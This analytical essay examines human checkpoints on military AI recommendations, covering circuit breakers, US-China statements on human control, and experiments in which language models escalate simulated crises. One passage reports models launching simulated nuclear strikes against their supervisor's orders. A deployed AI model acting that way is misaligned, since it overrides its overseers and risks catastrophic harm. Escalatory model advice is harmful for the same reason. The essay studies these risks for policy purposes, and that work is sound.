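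Cyber operations and drone swarms need a line between defence and attack. A program can block malicious traffic on its own side's network without human approval. If it pursues the intruder back into the intruder's network, it may accidentally enter networks that the rival uses to control nuclear weapons, which Horowitz and colleagues name as a possible cause of escalation. There is seldom a good reason to begin that pursuit within seconds. Similarly, defences can shoot at an incoming swarm immediately, but a commander who wants to launch one usually has time to get approval first.

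Mobile launchers are the hard case. An attacker may have only minutes before the launcher moves, and the strike could be extremely escalatory, particularly if the missile is nuclear. A checkpoint will sometimes let the target escape, but it will also sometimes prevent a misread image from leading a state to attack its rival's nuclear forces. That mistake is so bad that losing some targets to avoid it seems justified, at least before a war has begun.

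A state can also use the pause to protect itself. Phua (2026) accepts that delay is too risky in some crises, but wants governments to ask whether a response creates commitments that are hard to reverse. Bombers that take off can turn back, and a president who boards an aircraft can land again, so neither step needs to wait for the review that a strike would need. But a rival may misread these precautions. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a country readying a nuclear first strike might look similar to one preparing to launch only if attacked.

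How much a pause harms the side that observes it therefore depends a good deal on which of its forces would survive a first strike. In the payoff table, forces that can survive an attack move the slower side's payoff from −1.5 back towards −0.5, which raises the level of risk at which it would strike first. The United States can take an hour to review a retaliatory strike while its submarines are at sea, but China may feel less able to wait. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials fear a disarming strike and worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which is partly why China is investing in AI decision support.

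## The case that only shared rules slow a two-sided crisis

An American checkpoint applies only to American recommendations. While an American officer deliberates, a Chinese decision-support system following the same crisis would keep producing recommendations, using whatever American forces do as new data. Some people therefore think that a checkpoint on only one side cannot slow a crisis for long.

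A pause on one side slows the exchange only if the rival waits for an answer, and armed forces seldom take turns. While an American officer reviews a proposed strike, American ships may be dispersing and aircraft refuelling, and the rival's system can recommend responses to those movements. If the rival needs two minutes for each step and the American pause lasts ten, the rival can take five steps before the officer decides, compared with one if both sides have to pause for ten minutes.

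How much a second checkpoint adds depends on what it takes to end the exchange. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer refuses one escalatory step in five, and that a single refusal by either side ends the exchange. After three rounds, there is a 51% chance that the exchange is still going if one side has reviewers, and a 26% chance if both do. The one-sided checkpoint is worth having in this case.

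Suppose that each side will continue as long as the other does, so the exchange ends only if both refuse in the same round. A checkpoint on only one side can then never end it, and even checkpoints on both sides seldom do. Both reviewers will refuse together in only about one round in 25, so the exchange has an 88% chance of continuing past the third round.

Only shared rules can slow the second kind of crisis, but even a shared rule requiring human approval may be too weak. This is a reason to want a halt that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

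### Circuit breakers for both armies

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose such a halt in *Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They take the idea from stock markets, where an automatic "circuit breaker" stops trading if prices move too fast. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another deepened a sudden fall in share prices. Human investors made the fall worse by selling too, so the three doubt that putting people into a fast military exchange would necessarily calm it.

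People who argue that only shared rules slow a two-sided crisis expect military AI to escalate because its makers will want it to win. They compare its position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. In that position, escalating is the system's best next step even if its rival has paused.

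The case depends heavily on whether a crisis is a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which visible restraint achieves nothing. Most governments in a crisis are probably closer to the players in Schelling's model of mutual fear. Each of those players prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, so it has no reason to strike a rival that it trusts to wait, and visible restraint can help. A program told to maximise its chance of winning a battle may still face a prisoner's dilemma, because its goal leaves out the harm of a wider war. A government could correct that goal in its own systems without its rival's agreement.

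The circuit breaker would be based on an "escalation metric", a formula that combines signs such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every party to build a breaker tied to this metric into all its AI systems, including those that only advise. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers on all sides would temporarily halt or scale back offensive action. Surveillance and intelligence systems would keep running so commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

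A stock exchange can halt all trading at once because it controls the market, so no trader has to trust another to stop. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that wars have no such central authority, which makes an ordinary circuit breaker impractical. Their treaty would instead put the switch inside each army's software. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that countries can cooperate in this way. But that organisation's inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them over months or years, whereas a breaker would have to work within minutes, during a war, inside software that the enemy cannot inspect.

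The circuit breakers would also have to trip on both sides at the same time. Enemies disagree about how many troops are at the front and whether a cyberattack counts as a new front. If one army's estimate crosses the threshold ten minutes before the other's, its offensive systems will stop in the middle of a battle while the other army's keep going. An independent body could calculate a single figure for both, but it would need data that neither army would want to hand over.

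Keeping surveillance on may be difficult too where one platform handles both surveillance and targeting. Maven, for example, shows intelligence and potential targets on the same map.

Brown and colleagues concede that a halt could favour an aggressor that achieves its main aims without triggering the breaker. They would design the metric to detect subtler aggression, and would let defenders respond in proportion. They also acknowledge that defenders may suffer some short-term tactical defeats, which they consider worth accepting to keep a skirmish from turning into a wider war.

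That harm could be greater than they suggest. If an army lands on an island and the breaker trips a few hours later, the invader holds the island throughout the halt and can dig in, so a "short-term" defeat may be very hard to reverse. Letting defenders respond would help, but someone would have to decide who the defender is, and both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves. A narrower exemption for shooting down incoming missiles would avoid that dispute, but it wouldn't let the defender retake the island.

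### Rules for particular encounters

An agreement is easier to write if it covers only one kind of encounter. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Before that agreement, American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range, and some ships had collided. The two governments agreed, among other things, that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and their navies met every year to review incidents. The proposed agreement would set similar rules for what uncrewed ships and aircraft do when they meet another country's forces.

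Governments have some reason to be honest about rules of this kind. A navy whose uncrewed ship will fire on anything that comes within a certain distance wants other navies to know that distance. Because the rules concern how a vessel moves and signals, each side can also check compliance by watching, without seeing the vessel's software. But an agreement about encounters would not cover recommendations made inside a headquarters, so it would have done nothing about the false cargo report.

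Cyberattacks are much harder to observe than ships. The most dangerous target is probably the network through which a government commands its nuclear forces, because an intrusion there could look like the start of an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University addressed this risk in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both have taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

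Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, or an outsider could take it over. The country under attack might then have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered it.

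Jiang wants explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack a nuclear command system, and would also give some protection to energy, finance and health care. He worries about defensive programs as well as offensive ones, because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a hotline for AI incidents.

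Sisson's rule would still let a person order an attack on nuclear command. In a reply printed with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, suggests that both countries promise not to use AI at all to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

A promise of human control could make an accidental intrusion more dangerous if the rival believed the promise. If Beijing is sure that only people can start American attacks on its nuclear command, it will assume that a person ordered any intrusion it finds, even one caused by a malfunction. The promise therefore needs to come with a way to report accidents, which Jiang's hotline would provide.

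When Reuters reported on these proposals, neither government had publicly endorsed them. Negotiating them might be awkward even if both governments were willing, because the foreign ministry's arms control department handles military AI in Beijing, while the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it in Washington. The Straits Times adds that both governments are wary of measures that could slow their own technology.

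### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The official statements on human control are much shorter than these proposals. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's endorsement was new, but Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, trace the idea to the working paper that France, Britain and the United States had submitted two years earlier.

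Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced vaguer language on control. China's official summary of the meeting said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

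Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

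Bessent's sentences describe two different rules. A rule for any military decision would cover an intelligence report about a cargo ship, while a rule for major operations might not even cover boarding the ship. He didn't say which rule the presidents agreed on or what counts as a major operation.

The Chinese account contains neither rule. According to Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is close to the September wording and does not mention military decisions. It also says what the two countries should do without calling it an agreement.

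| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" operations, depending on which of Bessent's sentences one follows |
| What people must do | Keep control of the decision | Be "involved" |
| Who has described it | Both leaders affirmed it | Bessent; the Chinese account mentions only human control of AI in general |
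| Written wording | One sentence | None published |
| Legal force | Political statement | Spoken description of an understanding |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but weaker in every other respect. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by reading a summary and pressing a button. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving an operation as a whole would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation were enough, a general could approve a campaign and then leave the software to choose targets for days.

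No official text has since settled these questions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which suggests that the details are still to come. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no information about the guardrails' content or timing. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

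In a joint declaration with Russia in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They could have included a sentence on military AI. Its absence may mean that Beijing didn't want to commit itself, or only that officials hadn't finished the wording.

None of this is binding. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and channel announced in September have no enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. The same seems true of both statements on human control.

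The Lima statement creates a shared checkpoint in a limited sense, since both leaders endorsed human control over one kind of decision. The Shenzhen understanding will not clearly create one until Beijing confirms it. Even then it might change little, because people were involved throughout the Chinese cargo ship incident.

### What neither side can see

Both governments could sign a clear rule requiring a person to approve every escalatory recommendation, but if Lin is right about verification, neither could tell whether the other was following it.

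Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can do this for AI, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence of safety that experts in general would accept, let alone a suspicious foreign government.

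Kahl adds that outsiders cannot easily tell the systems covered by a rule from other systems. The same AI tools may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the systems internally, but they would also learn about weaknesses that their own side might exploit. A government may therefore refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promise.

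Software is also easy to change. An army could show inspectors a working checkpoint one day and switch it off the next. Each side would have to plan for the possibility that its rival might switch off its own checkpoint in a crisis, when the rival has the most reason to do so. For a commander making war plans, a shared checkpoint that can't be verified is therefore not very different from a one-sided one.

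Two honest governments could still disagree about what they had promised. Jiang fears that Washington and Beijing will use identical words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, writes in his reply to Sisson that in many systems humans only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene. An inspector who saw an officer at every console could not tell whether those officers had such a chance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime if nobody defines which decisions humans must make.

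Saltini and Pan would set a limit on risk as well as requiring a person in the loop. Borrowing from nuclear power regulation, they suggest that countries could agree to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers would start from an error, such as an AI system inventing threat data, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to catch it. To use invented figures, if such an error happened once a year, automatic cross-checks missed it one time in 1,000, and operators checking the source data missed it one time in 100, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a hundred times the limit, even with a person checking every alert.

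This is a better question to ask about a checkpoint than whether it exists. But the multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. The training tape of 1979 could have fooled every check that used the same sensor data. Saltini and Pan also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, and a rival would have no easy way to check the estimates. The method may be more useful to a government that wants to assess its own checkpoint, which it can do without an agreement.

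### What each side could observe

Supporters of shared rules can reply that rivals don't need to inspect each other's software to learn something about how it is used. The most modest step is to agree on terms. American and Chinese experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have produced parallel lists of terms, and Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. The lists show negotiators where the two sides disagree, though they don't settle those disagreements.

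Kahl would also have the two countries agree on how to classify failures and incidents. They would define when an AI-enabled action counts as intentional and when it counts as accidental or unauthorised, and would distinguish disrupting a system from destroying it. If American officials then described an intrusion as "unauthorised" during an incident, Chinese officials would know what they meant, though the claim could still be a lie.

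Exercises give rivals some behaviour to observe. Kahl proposes that each country notify the other before peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. Sun suggests joint crisis simulations. If an army's units regularly wait for approval in exercises, foreign observers have some evidence that the checkpoint is part of its routine. The army could stage this for the observers, but it would then have the drawback of training its own people in a procedure it meant to abandon. Liao finds that concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or worsens a war are missing, and simulations could also supply these.

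Kahl's most practical suggestion may be for the United States and China to promise that a person must authorise any use of a weapon in their routine peacetime encounters. In these encounters, their aircraft intercept each other and their ships shadow each other. Neither country could prove that the other's drones were obeying the promise, but both would see how those drones behaved many times a year. Shots fired without an obvious reason would be evidence that something had gone wrong. The promise would cover only peacetime, so it gives little indication of what either side would do in a war.

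Some restraints are visible in the equipment. Horowitz and Scharre suggested keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas and banning some uncrewed platforms that could launch nuclear weapons. A satellite may show whether a country has stationed a fleet of armed drones beside a disputed border, though it cannot show whether an officer approved a recommendation. Keeping the drones farther away also makes a pause safer. If they need three hours to reach their targets, the other side can spend one of those hours checking a warning. That distance may do more to slow a crisis than a promise about software, and it works even if the two sides disagree about what human control means.

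Notification is the step with the best record so far. The United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches, as do China and Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. China rejects calls to join any new notification agreement, but it voluntarily gave the United States and other countries notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It could similarly give advance notice of a large drone exercise without letting anyone inspect its software.

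## How often AI systems recommend escalation

A human checkpoint adds little if the AI system it checks almost never gives dangerous advice, and reviewers may not keep up if the system gives such advice every day. Armed forces do not appear to have published how often their systems recommend escalation. Researchers have instead tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, in simulated crises and counted how often they escalated. The results ranged from almost never to almost always across experiments, in a few cases for the same model.

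### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a model could send messages and pick up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

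All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Because each game contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game even from the calm start. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions, though companies don't normally deploy models in that state.

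*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts. Both groups played advisers to a US president during a crisis near Taiwan, the experts in 48 teams and the models in 80 games per configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

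Not all of the differences were escalatory. All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were readier to let a new AI weapon handle targeting. The oddest result concerns instructions. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. (The top priority was protecting American service members, which may be why.)

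Some of the rise in severity may also come from the scenarios. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six newer models and a group of human participants worked through the same crises, and both generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### Nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most widely reported experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

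GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, which may explain part of the change. In one story, each leader was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. If deadlines have this effect on fielded systems, the advice will be worst when officers feel least able to take time over it.

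The 95% figure counts games, and a long game offers many chances to cross a threshold at least once. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted actions and found that the most aggressive model chose options at or above a tactical nuclear strike at most 11% of the time. Two of those options are threats against cities rather than attacks. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to nuclear threats, which also fits Payne's data, since both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. The game also had an accident rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one, which produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

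GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate without much of a response. Restraint was bound to do badly under Payne's rules, which gave territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory action and let a side win by gaining enough of it. In a real crisis, a government that makes the bigger threat doesn't automatically gain territory. The losses are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a restrained side loses to an unrestrained one, which is the main worry about a one-sided checkpoint.

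### Advice on single questions

Two experiments from August 2026 are closer to how an officer might use a chatbot, because the model gives a recommendation instead of playing a country's ruler.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. The share that recommended using it was below 2% for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so.

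The models recommended nuclear options in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use.

A model often changed its answer when given the same prompt again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The recommendation an officer sees at a checkpoint may therefore depend partly on chance.

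In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with an opponent without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models in the prompt that the leadership expected to win, and under the rules a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. Each model ran 30 times in each of three situations and four languages.

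GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run, even when its country was about to win. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs and every French run. The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to reason in English.

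American and Chinese officers could therefore get different advice from the same model. Touchent didn't run tests in Chinese, so it's unknown which group, if either, would be advised to escalate more often.

### Experiments with little escalation

A year earlier, Payne (2025) had found almost no escalation in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. The study gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching the rival's move and escalating in disputes over sea areas, borders and trade. Negotiating brought a certain small gain, while escalating offered a one-in-four chance of a gain four times as large, so all the options were worth the same on average. In more than 700 decisions in English, the models escalated once. In a French version of the border dispute, they escalated about 5% of the time. Payne concluded that earlier warnings, such as those from Rivera and colleagues, were "overly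 simplistic".

One of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4, which crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 86% of its games in Payne's 2026 experiment.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a similar reversal within a single wargame. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They still avoided war when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

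### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the model does | How it answers | What the setup rewards | Most severe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Governs a country | 27 actions | The country's stated aims | Nuclear attacks: 0–0.21% of actions by safety-trained models |
| Payne, 2025 | Decides for a country | Three options | All options equally | Escalation: once in over 700 English decisions |
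| Payne, 2026 | Leads a country | 30 options | The more escalatory side | Tactical nuclear threshold: 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advises | Five options | Nothing specified | Nuclear use: under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Advises | Scale from 0 to 10 | Launching | Launches: 0–100% of runs |
| League and Dawson | Plays a country | Free text | Nothing, then one side's victory | No war, then nuclear use |

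Differences between models explain some of this variation, but not why GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers in Jensen and colleagues' study and in every English run in Touchent's. The models' age doesn't explain the variation either, since newer models were not consistently more or less aggressive than older ones.

The rewards in each setup are probably the best explanation for how often models escalated. They escalated most where escalation won the game, and hardly at all where it added risk but no extra gain. League and Dawson suspect that goals are the cause, but say they can't separate the effect of goals from that of free-form moves. Their third version suggests that models can escalate without a menu of moves to choose from. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately, which would cost little and resolve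 much of this uncertainty.

The options a model is given still have some influence on what it recommends. In Payne's 2026 study, 21 of the 30 options were escalatory, so a player choosing at random would escalate 70% of the time. Two of the five options Jensen and colleagues offered were nuclear, and their models chose those much less often than chance would predict. When they repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. A forced choice therefore hides some of the advice a model would give, though it doesn't seem to create a preference for nuclear weapons.

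The facts in the scenario also affect what a model recommends. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a national leader and rate its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. Across 640 versions of the question, each run 100 times, the average rating was 35. Strong public support raised the rating by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while heavy civilian deaths lowered it less than any other negative consequence did. If a fielded system weighs facts in a similar way, an overconfident estimate of victory could lead it to recommend an attack. A reviewer would have to check the estimate itself, because the reasoning built on it might look sensible.

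Whether the model leads or advises seems to matter less than one might expect. Models acting as advisers produced both the very low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark and the very high rate in Touchent's experiment. But none of these experiments changed only the model's role.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which they say discuss coercion and nuclear war far more than de-escalation. That could explain why models escalate readily once given a reason to, but not why the same model is restrained in one setup and reckless in another.

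### Changing the prompts and settings

If the setup causes much of the escalation, the people who run a system can reduce it before any recommendation reaches a checkpoint. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small Mistral model, ten times for each change. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

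These changes had large effects for very little work, and a government could make them to its own systems without asking its rival. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, and they did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims, so a system that always advised restraint would score very well even though it would be useless to a country under attack.

Prompts can also make models escalate more often. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that eight recent models escalated in 10.7% of cases with a neutral prompt, 10.9% with one invoking basic norms of international law, and 28.6% with one that stressed coercion. An officer in a crisis may type a question full of threats and deadlines, which could override even an engineer's careful standing instruction.

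### What rate to expect in a real headquarters

None of these percentages can be applied to a fielded system. The experiments cover only crises, whereas most of a military system's output is routine. A fielded system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that each such system may behave differently from the basic model and needs separate testing. Panda and Reddie argue more broadly in War on the Rocks that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how real crises unfold.

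The experiments also don't measure how many of the escalatory recommendations were bad, and those are the ones a checkpoint is meant to stop. A country whose ships are under attack may have good reason to shoot back. Jensen and colleagues did not score answers as right or wrong and had no human answers for comparison, so even if the 23% figure transferred perfectly, it would not show how many recommendations a reviewer should refuse.

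It still seems safe to expect some dangerous advice from AI systems, and more of it when officers tell them to win or give them a deadline.

If severe mistakes are rare, they are harder to catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is a severe mistake. Such a mistake would arrive about every 50 days, and a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time. A reviewer who tried harder, and wrongly stopped only 2% of the sound recommendations, would stop about 200 of them for each severe mistake that arrived. Commanders would probably lose patience with that reviewer, even without automation bias.

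Escalation may also come without a build-up that would warn the reviewer. Rivera and colleagues saw escalation scores jump by more than half in a single simulated day and could find no pattern in the jumps.

Testing cannot easily rule out such a mistake in advance. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe mistakes is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent, realistic cases with no severe mistakes. The benchmark has more answers than that, but its crisis answers all come from variations on 76 scenarios, and a real crisis may resemble none of them.

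A checkpoint can improve these odds by covering only recommendations to threaten or use force. If those make up one recommendation in 100, the reviewer sees two a day instead of 200, and one in 100 of the recommendations they see is a severe mistake. But this checkpoint would miss false reports like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo.

If the system can do more than advise, the checkpoint must also be able to physically block its actions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

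Asking a model the same question several times is an easy extra check. In the benchmark, 78% of the nuclear recommendations from DeepSeek's model came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer, so repeating the prompts would have shown that most of these recommendations were unstable. Repetition would have helped less with Gemini, which gave the most consistent answers in the crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

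## Whether the person at the checkpoint catches a bad recommendation

If the reviewer approves every recommendation, a one-sided checkpoint gives the rival extra time and does nothing for the side that uses it. The checkpoint is worth having only if a reviewer under pressure will sometimes reject a wrong recommendation that the system rates with high confidence.

### The claim that approval becomes routine

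Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, expect the reviewer to become a rubber stamp. They argue that AI will hand officers decisions faster than they can think about them, and that the officers won't be able to slow the flow. As a backlog builds up, officers will find ways to clear it, such as approving recommendations in batches, skipping required checks, or changing the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The organisation can still say that it has a human in the loop, because somebody signs off at some level.

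One example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly picked out targets in Gaza. One user said that each target took 20 seconds to review and that the reviewer had "zero added value as a human". Accounts differ on how typical this was. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of operators having only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

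Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites the two Patriot shootings of 2003 as examples of rubber-stamping. In the first, which destroyed a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. That safeguard failed in the second shooting because an officer ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

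The two sets of critics want opposite remedies. Hill and Gerras think that AI systems that can kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that guarantees people a minimum time to decide. Both have mainly fast combat in mind, with many targets and little time for each. In a crisis short of war, a headquarters may see only a few escalatory recommendations a day. A backlog is then less likely, but a reviewer can still trust the machine too much.

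### What the West Point experiment found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had either seven or ten seconds to check three features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten real ones. The cadet answered first, then usually received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

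The comparison group was 702 people from an earlier run of the same experiment. They were members of the public in nine countries, not just the United States, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

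This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for skill helps, but it can't account for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

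The setup also made the reviewer's job easier. Every participant committed to an answer before hearing the AI's and had the picture as independent evidence. An officer who opens a finished intelligence report has neither advantage, so 8% may be closer to the best case than to what a real headquarters should expect.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The trial counts suggest that this figure includes trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. If so, the figure greatly overstates the participants' distrust of AI.

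The comparison group came from a larger study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with more knowledge judged it more accurately. A short course on AI could therefore make a reviewer worse if it produces familiarity without much understanding. In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answers when told that the source had been thoroughly tested.

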